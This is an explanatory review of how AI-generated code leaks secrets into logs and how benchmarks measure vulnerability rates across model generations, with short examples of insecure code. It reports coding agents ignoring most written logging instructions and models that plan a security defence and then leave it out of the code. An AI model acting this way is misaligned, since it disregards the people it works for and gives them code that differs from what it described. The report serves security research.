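Developers can also create the labels that public code lacks. They can run a generated program with a made-up password, search its log for that password and penalise the program if it appears. This test still misses leaks that it doesn't trigger and secrets that the tester didn't plant. The FALCON reward system already checks logs for signs of harm during training. The shortage of labels is a limitation of existing data, so it may not last.

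### Conflicting aims

A programmer who asks for better logging often wants more detail, and that detail sometimes exposes secrets. Ouatiti and colleagues cite earlier research on distributed systems in which many failures left no log entry. An engineer investigating such a failure would welcome a log that showed every header. If printing the headers helps in 95 programs out of 100 and leaks a credential in the other five, training a model on what users like could easily reinforce the practice.

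A similar conflict affects Flask, a Python library for building web applications. Flask's debug mode opens an interactive console when something fails. This is convenient for the developer, but anyone else who can reach the console may be able to read the application's data and run code. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes a test in which seven AI tools each wrote code for 81 prompts. Debug mode accounted for 69% of the 381 cases of exposed information.

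Most of those tools are now old, but newer models have a related problem. *AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) tested six models in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Exposed debugging information was the second most common weakness, accounting for 18 of the 175 confirmed findings.

One tool in the earlier test, Amazon's CodeWhisperer, never turned debug mode on, and the researchers suspect that Amazon designed it that way. A company can apparently resolve the conflict when a single setting controls it, but this is harder with a logging statement because its safety depends on the surrounding program.

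Whether agents log more than people depends on how you measure it. Ouatiti and colleagues studied 81 repositories, 77 of which had logging changes. In 45 of those 77 (58.4%), agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. But in the repositories where both agents and people changed logging, agents typically added about 30% more logging statements per 1,000 changed lines.

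That 30% mostly reflects the size of the changes. Small pull requests tend to contain more logging per line, and the agents' pull requests were smaller. Their median was 1,279 changed lines, compared with about 2,770 for people. Among pull requests of more than 2,500 lines, the two groups had almost identical rates, at 1.64 and 1.59 logging statements per 1,000 lines. Across all 77 repositories, the difference in logging per line was not statistically significant.

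The researchers also checked whether agents followed written instructions about logging. They had a linked issue (a description of the task) or a general instruction file for 1,308 of the agents' pull requests. Only 61 of these pull requests (4.7%) came with an instruction about logging.

| Where the instruction was | What it asked for | Pull requests | Agent complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked issue | Add logging | 5 | 2 |
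| Linked issue | Change logging | 8 | 3 |
| Linked issue | Remove logging | 2 | 0 |
| Instruction file | Add logging | 36 | 3 |
| Instruction file | Remove logging | 10 | 10 |

The paper's main figure, that agents failed to comply 67% of the time, matches 10 of the 15 requests in linked issues. Across both sources, agents failed to comply with 41 of the 49 requests to add or change logging (84%). The perfect score for removing logging means little because all ten cases come from one project, which told agents to delete their debugging statements before finishing, and the agents may never have written any.

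More specific wording did not seem to help, since agents followed only 3 of the 11 detailed requests in linked issues. But 15 requests are too few for a precise estimate. Some agents may not have received the instruction file, and a general rule to log errors may not have applied to some of the changes. The researchers give Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as examples of the models these agents used, so newer agents may follow instructions better.

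The study counted logging statements and recorded their level, length and position, but did not check whether the values they printed were sensitive. It therefore can't show whether agents leak secrets more often than people, or whether they would obey a rule such as "never log tokens".

The conflict between useful logs and safe logs may also be smaller than it looks, because an engineer rarely needs the secret itself. If a server rejects a request, it helps to know whether the request had an `Authorization` header at all. If a stray character has got into the key, the length may be enough to reveal it:

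```python
auth = request.headers.get("Authorization", "")
logger.error("request failed: auth header has %d characters", len(auth))
```

This line keeps some of the diagnostic value without printing the token. Its main disadvantage is that it takes more effort to write. The programmer has to guess which details will matter, whereas printing the whole object takes one expression and may help with problems nobody foresaw.

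### Indirect flow

Secrets can also reach a log when the logging statement doesn't refer to them directly. The following code reads the six-digit code that a website sends to a user's phone:

```python
try:
    code = int(form["code"])
except ValueError as err:
    logger.warning("bad login form: %s", err)
```

If Alice types her password into the wrong box, `int` can't convert it to a number, and Python's error message quotes the text that caused the problem:

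```
bad login form: invalid literal for int() with base 10: 'hunter2'
```

The log now contains Alice's password. The variable in the logging call is `err`, the form field is called `code`, and the part of the message that contains the password comes from Python itself.

Converting an object to text can have the same effect. Here a program defines a simple record and logs it after creating an account:

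```python
@dataclass
class Account:
    name: str
    api_key: str

account = Account("alice", "9b27d0c4")
logger.info("created %s", account)
```

Python generates the printed form of such a record automatically and by default includes every field, so the log receives `created Account(name='alice', api_key='9b27d0c4')`. Samza's configuration object exposed passwords in much the same way. SecLogging also includes HIVE-20644, a case where Apache Hive put a function's arguments or a whole row of data into its exception messages, so any code that logged the exception would also log users' data.

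AI-generated code often passes on exception text unfiltered. *Security of LLM-generated Code* attributes 29% of its 381 cases of exposed information to unfiltered exceptions. It describes an attacker who triggers an error and learns about the application's structure and SQL commands, which suggests that the text reached the attacker directly and not only through a log file. The figure is good evidence of the pattern but doesn't measure how often credentials end up in logs.

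People also write code that logs credentials. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares code that was probably AI-generated with similar human code from the same projects. Warnings about error messages that reveal sensitive information (CWE-209) were among the ten most common types for the human code but not for the AI code. The AI code had relatively more warnings about exception handling, and log injection was in its top ten. In 58.4% of the repositories that Ouatiti and colleagues studied, AI agents and people put almost the same share of their logging statements in error-handling blocks.

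One could reply that indirect flow can be handled mechanically. Data-flow analysis can follow a value from a form field through an exception into a log. A programmer can also declare the key in `Account` as `api_key: str = field(repr=False)`, which keeps it out of the record's printed form and therefore out of any log statement that uses that form. A model could learn to do this routinely, which would be easier than checking each logging statement.

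But both solutions require somebody to identify the secret first. That is easy for `api_key`, which is clearly named where the record is defined. It is much harder for the login form, because nobody expects the `code` field to contain a password. A rule against logging any exception text would prevent that leak, but it would also discard the message that usually explains what went wrong.

### How small risks add up

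A program can contain many logging statements, so a low risk for each one can still produce a high risk overall. Suppose a program has 40 logging statements, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret. The chance of at least one leak is

```
1 − (1 − 0.02)^40 = 1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.554
```

or about 55%. The 2% is an illustration, because no study has measured the real figure. Forty statements are not many. At about 1.6 per 1,000 lines, the density that Ouatiti and colleagues found in large pull requests, a program of 25,000 lines would have that many. To keep the overall chance below 5%, each statement's risk would have to be no more than about 0.13%, or one in 780.

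Independence is a poor assumption, though, because several statements may print the same object and so tend to leak together. A model that has learned to print the whole request after one kind of failure will probably do the same after others. Programs also differ in how many secrets they handle. The table shows how much this matters when the average risk per statement stays at 2%.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one leak |
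|---|---|
| All 40 statements are independent | 55.4% |
| Eight objects, each printed by five statements that leak together | 14.9% |
| All 40 statements print one shared object | 2.0% |
| Half of programs have no secrets, and the others have a 4% risk per statement | 40.2% |

The expected number of leaking statements is 0.8 in every row. When leaks cluster, fewer programs leak, but an affected program writes the secret in more places. Clustering also makes repair easier, since a single change to the shared object can fix all the statements that print it. In the last row, the average combines programs that handle secrets, which have an 80% chance of at least one leak, with programs that don't, which have no chance of one.

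### Direct evidence on logged secrets in generated code

Researchers have published very little on how often generated code writes secrets to logs, and there is no reliable rate for current models. The most direct result is in a news report, *AI generated code found to produce predictable weaknesses* (Bushell-Embling, 2026). Secure Code Warrior, a company that sells security training to developers, evaluated 1,760 complete codebases written by 16 models. The codebases averaged 15 confirmed vulnerabilities each, 4.3 of them severe. Of the 86 types of weakness, CWE-532, the insertion of sensitive information into log files, was the most common.

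This ranking supports the view that logged secrets are common in generated code, and it is based on whole codebases, where context-dependent leaks can appear. But it doesn't show what share of the codebases leaked a credential. It also depends on what counts as sensitive. A detector that flags every logged email address would rank CWE-532 high even if few programs exposed a password. Secure Code Warrior also has a commercial interest in showing that developers need security training.

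Large tests of AI models measure log injection more often than the logging of secrets. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) covers more than 150 models and four weaknesses, which include log injection but not writing secrets to logs. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that log injection stayed near the maximum rate in every model family they tested, including the newest releases. The Python programs typically logged a string such as `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"` without removing line breaks from `msg`.

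Missing labels explain that result better than missing information does. Programmers often log messages unchanged, and the code works until somebody attacks it. A model needs no further context to see that the function's message comes from outside, and removing the line breaks is a sensible precaution in nearly any program. The test prompts did not mention security, so the models may have known about the precaution and not used it. The result still suggests that more context alone would not make a model's logging safe.

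Studies of AI-written code on GitHub also provide little evidence about logged secrets. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examined 733 pieces of code, mostly written with Copilot in 2022 and 2023, and found 628 weaknesses of 43 types. None is labeled CWE-532, for writing sensitive information to a log file, but twelve are labeled CWE-312, for storing sensitive information unencrypted. Some of those twelve could be logged secrets, because a single CodeQL rule can correspond to several CWE numbers and the researchers assigned the final labels by hand.

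*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) covers 7,117 files in which a comment credited an AI tool, most often ChatGPT. CodeQL found 4,241 weaknesses of 77 types. Log injection was among the five most common in ChatGPT's TypeScript code, but CWE-532, the writing of sensitive information to log files, was not in the top five for any combination of tool and language.

These low counts are weak evidence that the code was safe. Both studies used static analysis, and a rule that recognises secrets by name would miss the logging calls above that print `err` and `account`. Neither study ran the programs with a planted credential and then searched the logs, which would have caught such leaks whatever the variables were called.

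## How often generated code is vulnerable

Published vulnerability rates for AI-generated code range from about a quarter of programs to more than 70%, largely because researchers test in different ways. Two studies from July 2026 tested GPT-5.5. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) rated GPT-5.5's code secure in 68% of tasks. The other study, funded by the security company Checkmarx, also tested three other models. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the four models' answers were both working and secure 24% to 36% of the time.

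### Why the rates differ

Researchers test models on tasks where a careless solution is insecure. The 2025 edition of Veracode's report, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, gives the example of a developer who asks for a database query without specifying how to build it. The model can join strings or use a parameterised query. Both return the right data, but joining strings can allow SQL injection. The vulnerability rate on such tasks measures how often a model makes a mistake when it has the chance. The share of all generated code that is vulnerable is probably lower, since many functions, such as one that adds two numbers, offer no such chance.

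The measured vulnerability rate also depends on the mix of tasks. In Veracode's July results, models wrote secure code in 87% of the cryptography tasks and 83% of the SQL injection tasks, but in only 15% of the cross-site scripting tasks and 12% of the log injection tasks. The same models would have had a vulnerability rate of 15% on a test of only cryptography and SQL injection, and 86.5% on a test of only cross-site scripting and log injection.

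The choice of detector can have as large an effect. In SecurityEval's early check of Copilot's code, described above, manual review found a vulnerability rate of 74%, about four times the 18% found by CodeQL.

Static analysis can flag too few programs or too many, as *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found. On the SecEvalPlus benchmark, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs failed at least one security test, but static analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of them. On another benchmark, the analysers flagged 75.5% to 89.6% of the working programs, although only 45.5% to 58.0% were insecure, and a flagged program was hardly more likely to be insecure than one picked at random.

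Some researchers check each warning by hand, as Cankurt did in a February 2026 study for AppSec Santa. The study ran five static analysers on 534 programs and found a confirmed vulnerability in about one in four. Checking by hand removes false alarms but can't recover flaws that all five analysers missed, so the true rate was probably higher. Dynamic tests also miss flaws, because each test usually attacks only the weakness its task was designed to expose.

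Researchers also have to decide how to score programs that don't work. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, describe a task for which DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote a working program with a path traversal flaw. When they applied a technique meant to make the code more secure, the model wrote a simple program unrelated to the task. That program passed every security test, so a study that scored security separately from functionality would have recorded an improvement.

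### Measuring the gap

Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, introduced two measures that deal with this problem. Suppose a model writes n programs, of which p pass the functional tests and b pass both the functional and the security tests. Then

```
functionality-security gap      = p/n − b/n
conditional vulnerability rate  = (p − b) / p
```

The gap is the number of working but insecure programs as a share of all programs. The conditional vulnerability rate is the same number as a share of working programs only.

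If a model writes 100 programs, and 94 work but only 66 of those are secure, the gap is 28 percentage points. The conditional vulnerability rate is 28/94, or about 30%, because 28 of the 94 working programs are insecure. The table compares this model with a weaker one with the same gap.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 94 | 50 |
| Programs that work and are secure | 66 | 22 |
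| Functionality-security gap | 28 points | 28 points |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | 30% | 56% |
| Programs that are broken, insecure or both | 34% | 78% |

Among working programs, the weaker model's are insecure nearly twice as often as the stronger model's, but the gap doesn't show this. The last row matters to someone who wants a usable program on the first attempt. All three measures are legitimate, and an article could call any of them the share of AI code that fails on security.

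The number of attempts also changes the result. If a model writes 100 programs for a task and b of them are working and secure, the chance that a random selection of k programs includes at least one of these is

```
1 − C(100 − b, k) / C(100, k)
```

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Averaged over all tasks, this gives a score called func-sec@k. Replacing b with p gives func@k, the equivalent for programs that work. The gap for k attempts is the difference between the two scores.

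If 10 of the 100 programs are working and secure, the chance of getting at least one of them is 10% with one attempt and 99.9% with 50. The score for 50 attempts therefore shows whether a model can produce a secure solution at all. It is a poor guide to what a developer will get, because someone still has to work out which of the 50 programs are secure.

### Thirty-two models over three generations

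Researchers still cite an early vulnerability rate of about 40%, from a 2021 study of GitHub Copilot by Pearce and colleagues at New York University. The team tested Copilot in 89 scenarios, according to AppSec Santa. The gap between their 40% and Cankurt's one in four, five years later, doesn't show that vulnerability rates have fallen, because the two studies used different prompts and detectors. Measuring progress requires giving successive models the same tasks and checking their code with the same tests.

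Santos de Moura and colleagues did this with two proprietary model families, from Google and OpenAI, and five open-weight families, whose parameters anyone can download: Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. From each family they chose three successive generations of the flagship model and any smaller, cheaper versions. The 32 models were released between February 2024 and August 2026.

The tasks came from CWEval, a benchmark of 119 programming tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python that covers 31 types of weakness. A model receives part of a source file containing the first line of a function, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use, and then writes the function's body. The prompts describe operations that matter for security but never mention security. One set of tests checks that the program works, and another runs it on an input designed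 to trigger the weakness. The researchers tested 100 programs per task for each model, or 380,800 in total.

In all seven families, the newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest. But the newest flagships still wrote insecure code that worked. With one attempt, their gaps ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how many percentage points the gap changed from the oldest flagship to the newest. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

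| Family | One attempt | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | −5.0 | −3.3* |
| Z.ai | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | −3.7 | no significant change |
| Google | −2.7* | −10.7 |

Google's models improved more than their gaps with one attempt show. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote working code 69% of the time and had a gap of about 31 points, which implies that about 44% of its working programs were insecure. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote working code 94% of the time and had a gap of 28 points, so about 30% of its working programs were insecure. The gap stayed almost the same because the newer model also wrote many more working programs, and some of those were insecure.

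Progress was uneven within model families. OpenAI's gap was narrowest in the middle generation, GPT-5, and about three points wider in GPT-5.6 Sol. With 50 attempts, the gaps for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot widened by four to seven points in the middle generation, then narrowed. The models in that generation apparently couldn't securely solve some tasks that their predecessors could, even though a typical single attempt was no less secure than before.

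Smaller models were sometimes less secure than the flagship of the same generation. The researchers found a significant difference in nine of 22 comparisons, and the smaller model had the wider gap in eight of those. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro with one attempt. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote working code almost as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro but secure code less often, so a developer who compared the two only on functional tests would not have noticed the difference in security.

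### Weaknesses that persist and weaknesses that return

The near-total failure on log injection described earlier occurred in all five languages. HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), which results from a similar mistake, was almost as persistent, and only OpenAI's models made progress on it. A web server's reply begins with headers, each on its own line. If a program copies a visitor's input into a header without removing line breaks, an attacker can add more headers or replace the page that follows.

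Santos de Moura and colleagues argue that the models can avoid these flaws, because the fix for each is a single step that removes the line breaks. They have some evidence for response splitting, where GPT-5 protected more than half of its working programs, although GPT-5.6 Sol partly lost this gain. No model did anything similar for log injection, so for that weakness their argument depends on how easy the fix is. The test also covers only the function itself, which could be harmless in a real system if the logging software stores each message as a separate record and escapes line breaks.

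On some individual weaknesses, newer models did worse than older ones. One task asks for a function that searches a text for a pattern, with the caller supplying both. Older flagships wrote a plain text search. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek instead treated the pattern as a regular expression, a small language for describing text. In Python, the difference looks roughly like this:

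```python
pattern in text              # plain search
re.search(pattern, text)     # regular expression
```

The second line is more flexible, but it lets an attacker stall the program. The pattern `(a+)+$` matches a run of a's at the end of the text and lets Python divide that run into groups in any way. If the text is thirty a's followed by a b, no division works, and Python may try about a billion of them before the match fails. MITRE's catalogue lists this as uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400). A reviewer might well have seen the second line as an improvement because it is more general.

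Other weaknesses also returned in newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated integer overflow, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflow among the newest-generation models. OpenAI's newest models did worse than GPT-4o on out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory beyond the end of an array. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smaller model, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses with the highest average rates.

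These results for single weaknesses are less reliable than the overall gaps. Several weaknesses have only one or two tasks, and a model often solves the same task the same way, so 100 programs for one task aren't 100 independent samples. The researchers therefore read the insecure programs by hand and reported a cause only if it recurred. The log injection result is stronger because they tested that weakness in all five languages.

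Some of the newer models' overall improvement could also come from training on the benchmark. CWEval is public and older than most of the models, so its tasks and solutions may have been in their training data. But this can't explain why the newer models still fail on log injection.

### Safe and unsafe defaults

The same models made some mistakes often in one language and almost never in another. Santos de Moura and colleagues traced several of these differences to what the language's libraries require or what the prompt contains.

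One task is to check a signed token, a string that a server issues after login and later accepts as proof of who the user is. The program should accept only the signing algorithm that the server uses. In Go and C, 73% and 71% of the working programs were insecure, typically because they checked the signature but accepted any algorithm from a family called HMAC. In Python, only 4% were insecure. The Python library refuses to decode a token unless the programmer names an algorithm, so nearly every program contained something like this:

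```python
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])
```

An attacker still needs the secret key to forge a signature with any HMAC algorithm, so this fault is less serious than accepting unsigned tokens. But its rate differs greatly between languages. The low rate in Python is little evidence that the models took algorithm safety into account, because a Python program has to name an algorithm to work.

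Python did much worse on YAML, a text format that programs often use for settings. Python's YAML library has a loader that can build any kind of Python object, which allows a malicious file to run commands. It also has a safe version:

```python
settings = yaml.load(text, Loader=Loader)   # can run an attacker's commands
settings = yaml.safe_load(text)             # reads plain data only
```

The prompt for this task imports the unsafe `Loader`. About four in five working Python programs used it and were insecure. The rest called `safe_load` and were secure. In JavaScript, where the YAML loader is safe by default, none of the working programs were insecure.

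The 80% figure partly reflects the prompt, because a model could reasonably take the imported loader as an instruction to use it. But real files contain such imports too, so completion models will often be given them. Similarly, when the task was to unpack an archive, the C and C++ programs copied an example from the prompt that didn't check where the files would go. The Go prompt had no such example, and most of the Go programs included a check.

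The researchers conclude that models follow the shortest path the language or the prompt offers, safe or not. This agrees with the earlier account of next-token prediction, in which a model predicts what most often followed similar contexts in its training data. If a library makes the safe call compulsory, nearly all working code using the library will contain it, and a model trained on that code will reproduce it. For logging, the shortest path is to print the whole object. The self-masking password type proposed for Kafka would make that safe.

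### A second study of successive models

Cannavale and colleagues ran the same benchmark on 12 models, four each from the GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama series. Santos de Moura and colleagues also tested GPT models, but not Claude or Llama. They collected ten programs per task and reported the gap for ten attempts.

| Series | Oldest and newest version | Change in gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
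| GPT | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.2 | −21.6 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5, 4.5 | −12.9 | 17.7 |
| Llama | Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout | −1.9 (not significant) | 25.2 |

The title *Smarter, but Not Safer* fits only the Llama results, because GPT and Claude did improve. The researchers put that improvement at about five percentage points and call it "practically marginal," but five points is roughly the size of the first step in each series, such as from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. The improvement over all four versions was several times larger. Most models already wrote working code for over 90% of the tasks, so the gap between working code and secure code could narrow this much only if more of the solutions were secure.

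Neither study found a model family that had closed the gap. Both found log injection in nearly all working programs that could contain it, and both found that the newest proprietary models did worse on out-of-bounds reads. Their figures for OpenAI are also close, though the studies tested mostly different versions. With one attempt, the gap fell from 36 to 14 points in Cannavale and colleagues' study and from 30 to 13 in the other.

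The two studies disagree about open-weight models. Cannavale and colleagues found that the two proprietary series improved and Llama did not, and concluded that open-weight models were stagnating. Santos de Moura and colleagues found significant improvement in all five of their open-weight families, whether the models had one attempt or 50. Their evidence is stronger because it covers five open-weight families rather than one. Llama 4 Scout, the last Llama model tested, is also a poor endpoint for the series because it uses only 17 billion parameters at a time, compared with 70 billion for its predecessors. Cannavale and colleagues chose it because they could not run the larger versions.

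Cannavale and colleagues attribute the new out-of-bounds reads to advanced models attempting more sophisticated C code and making subtle mistakes in it, which is plausible but which they did not test. All of the relevant working programs from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this flaw, while none from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Such an abrupt change could easily come from one or two tasks that the newer models solve differently. The researchers also switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning to make it comparable with older models, so developers who use it with reasoning may get different results.

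### Veracode's series

Veracode has published the longest-running series of industry figures, beginning in July 2025. According to its spring 2026 description, Veracode gives each model 80 tasks, five for every combination of four languages and four weaknesses. The model completes a function from a comment, without any security instruction, and Veracode's static analyser checks the result. Veracode sells such analysers, so it has a commercial interest in finding that AI-generated code needs checking.

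The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the code was secure. The 2025 figures for each weakness come from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*. The October 2026 figures come from Vonk's blog post about Veracode's latest update, *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026).

| | 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
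| Cryptography | 85.6 | 86 | 87 | 87.4 |
| SQL injection | 80.4 | 82 | 83 | 83.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Log injection | 12 | 13 | 12 | 12.6 |
| Simple average of the four | 47.9 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 50.4 |
| Veracode's overall average | 55 | 55 | 56 | 62 |

In July 2026 Veracode said progress had stalled. On 29 October it announced the "first meaningful gain" since the series began, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73% (Veracode, 2026). TechRadar covered the update the next day under a gloomier headline, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

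The overall average doesn't match the results for individual weaknesses. If every weakness has the same number of tasks, the two averages in the table should be equal, but in October they were almost 12 points apart. Vonk noticed this and could not explain it. He confirmed that the 18 models' scores average 62.1%, and pointed out that three extra points on one of four weaknesses would raise the overall average by less than one point.

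One possible explanation is that the overall average covers only the latest models, while the breakdowns also include older ones. The July report contains a hint of this. It gives averages of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose models, but 56% overall, and an overall average can't be higher than the averages of both its parts. Suppose the October breakdown combines 150 earlier models, which scored what the July table shows, with 18 new ones. The new models must then have scored about x on cross-site scripting, where

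```
(150 × 15 + 18 × x) / 168 = 18,   so x = 43
```

The same calculation gives 91% for cryptography, 90% for SQL injection and 18% for log injection. The four estimates average about 60%, close to the published 62%. Rounding in the July figures could shift each estimate by four points or more. Veracode's spring update describes its 55% as an average across all models, which doesn't fit this explanation. But if the explanation is right, the newest models are much better at avoiding cross-site scripting than the table suggests, and still poor at log injection. Santos de Moura and colleagues found the same pattern in OpenAI's flagship models, which stopped making the cross-site scripting mistake.

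The record of 73% is also only a small improvement. In November 2025, Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 on the same kind of 80-task test. Each task is worth 1.25 points, so the best score rose by about one task in a year. The October announcement compares the record with a "previous high of 68%", which was GPT-5.5's score in July, but even that five-point difference is only about four tasks.

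Veracode says models do poorly on cross-site scripting and log injection because they have to follow data through many lines or files. Real applications often require this, but it doesn't explain failures on these tests well, because each task asks for one function in which the unsafe input and the place where it ends up should normally both be visible. Java has the lowest score of the four languages, at about 30%. Veracode's explanation is that models learned from large amounts of old Java code written before modern security practices. This would fit the findings on defaults, but Veracode has not tested it.

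### The study funded by Checkmarx

Checkmarx, which like Veracode sells tools that find vulnerabilities, paid for the July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report. The company told Lagonsin that it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Kabanov gave 200 tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some tasks came from CyberSecEval, which tests short pieces of code, and others from SusVibes, which uses whole repositories.

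Between 83% and 95% of the models' answers worked, compared with 44% to 61% for older models. Lagonsin writes that 24% to 36% of all answers were both working and secure, but according to the summary on Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* page, that range is the share of working code that was secure. The difference is small because most of the code worked. If a model writes working code 90% of the time and its security figure is 30%, then 33% of its working code is secure by Lagonsin's description and 30% by the summary's.

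Both this study and the one by Santos de Moura and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its answers were working and secure 66% of the time on CWEval and no more than 36% of the time on SusVibes. The gap reflects a difference between the benchmarks rather than a change in the model's ability. SusVibes tasks come from repositories with real past vulnerabilities, which are probably harder to avoid than the flaws in a single short function. CyberSecEval also detects insecure code by matching patterns, and Santos de Moura and colleagues report that its detector found 79% of the flaws that people had identified.

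Kabanov also found that telling the models to follow good security practice raised the share of working, secure solutions on the repository tasks by only one to eight percentage points. Asking them to reason harder didn't make the code more secure and halved the number of working solutions. Requiring a threat model, a written list of possible attacks, before the code raised the share to between 43% and 49%. Adding a security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%, but the extra steps made generation four to five times as expensive.

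In several cases a model described the right defence in its planning notes and then left it out of the code. Checkmarx vice president Eran Kinsbruner called this "an execution gap" rather than a gap in knowledge. These cases support the view that models fail to use some of what they know, but Lagonsin does not say how many there were. The general instruction had a modest effect, which suggests that a reminder alone is not enough for most of these tasks.

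### How security can be both stalled and improving

An average over all tested models can stay flat while every developer's models improve. Suppose two companies' models score 60% and 50% one year, for an average of 55%. The next year each scores six points higher, but a third company's model is added and scores 43%, so the average is still 55%. Something similar may have happened in Veracode's series. The 2026 edition of *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* reports that GPT-5.5 reached 68% in July, while six of the 11 models tested scored between 50% and 53%.

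Between autumn 2025 and October 2026, Veracode's overall average rose by about seven points, while the best score rose by only one. Someone who always chose the best available model would therefore have seen almost no progress on this test. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise in the average may come from the choice of models.

The amount of improvement also depends on the measure. For the same programs from Google's flagship models, the gap suggests that little changed, but the share of working programs that were insecure fell by about a third. Security can also improve on average while a particular weakness gets worse or stays the same. Out-of-bounds reads got worse in OpenAI's models, and two years of upgrades did almost nothing to prevent forged log entries.

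## Coding agents, real repositories and human review

Coding agents often write insecure code even when they can read the whole project. In several benchmarks, an agent has to add a feature to a real repository. In the 2025 tests, even the best agents produced working, secure code for less than a quarter of the tasks. Newer agents do better, but a review from October 2026 still found code that worked but was insecure on about four tasks in ten. AI-assisted code has also added many credentials and vulnerabilities to public repositories, but it is much harder to tell whether people working without AI would have made fewer mistakes.

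### Tests on whole applications and repositories

An agent with access to the whole repository can find the callers of a function like `send` and see that one of them passes a bearer token. If missing information were the main cause of insecure code, this access should help a lot.

In BaxBench, a model writes an entire web backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server, from a description and a specification of the requests it must answer. The testers check that the finished program works and then run attacks that security experts designed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that in a 2025 test these attacks succeeded against around half of each model's working programs. The models could not have lacked information about callers or other files, since they had written all the code themselves. The newer Gemma 4 31B also scored low on BaxBench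 in Xu and colleagues' tests.

SusVibes tests agents on existing projects. Its name refers to "vibe coding", in which a user describes the software they want and accepts the agent's code with little review. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, started from more than 20,000 commits that fixed known vulnerabilities and kept Python projects in which the fix also changed the tests. For each fix, they took the version of the project before it and removed the vulnerable feature. They then had a language model write a request for that feature without mentioning the security problem.

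The agent has to put the feature back. Its solution counts as working if it passes the project's existing tests, and as secure if it also passes the tests that came with the fix. The 186 tasks cover 79 types of weakness, and the average repository has 236,000 lines of code in 1,186 files.

One task comes from Django, a Python framework for websites. The agent had to write a function that checks a password against its stored hash. In simplified form, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote this:

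```python
def verify_password(password, stored):
    if password is None or not is_usable(stored):
        return False                         # answers at once
    return hasher.verify(password, stored)   # slow on purpose
```

The function gives the right answer every time, but its response time can reveal which usernames are real. Django prevents this by doing the slow hashing even when a username doesn't exist. The agent's version returns `False` early when an account exists but has no usable password, so it replies faster than it would for a nonexistent account, and an attacker can use the difference to collect valid usernames. The secure version runs a fake check that takes the same amount of time. This vulnerability is context-dependent because an early `return False` is harmless in most programs, though the agent had the rest of Django's code available when it wrote this one.

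The table shows results for models released in 2025. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of tasks with a working solution and the second is the percentage with a working, secure one.

| Agent software | Claude 4 Sonnet | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0 / 11.8 | 21.5 / 5.4 | 18.3 / 6.5 | 37.1 / 12.9 |
| OpenHands | 53.2 / 11.8 | 36.0 / 9.1 | 19.9 / 8.1 | 50.5 / 10.8 |
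| Claude Code | 41.4 / 5.9 | 40.3 / 8.6 | 12.9 / 3.8 | 34.9 / 6.5 |

Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent solved the most tasks, but about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. The same model produced half as many secure solutions in Claude Code, so the software around the model affects the results even when the repository is the same.

These agents had already received a general reminder to consider security. When Zhao and colleagues also told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness each task involved, its share of working, secure solutions rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, a gain of about six tasks. On the short tasks in Xu and colleagues' study, naming the weakness was enough to make most programs safe. In a large repository, an agent told the type of weakness still has to work out where it could arise and how the existing code already handles it.

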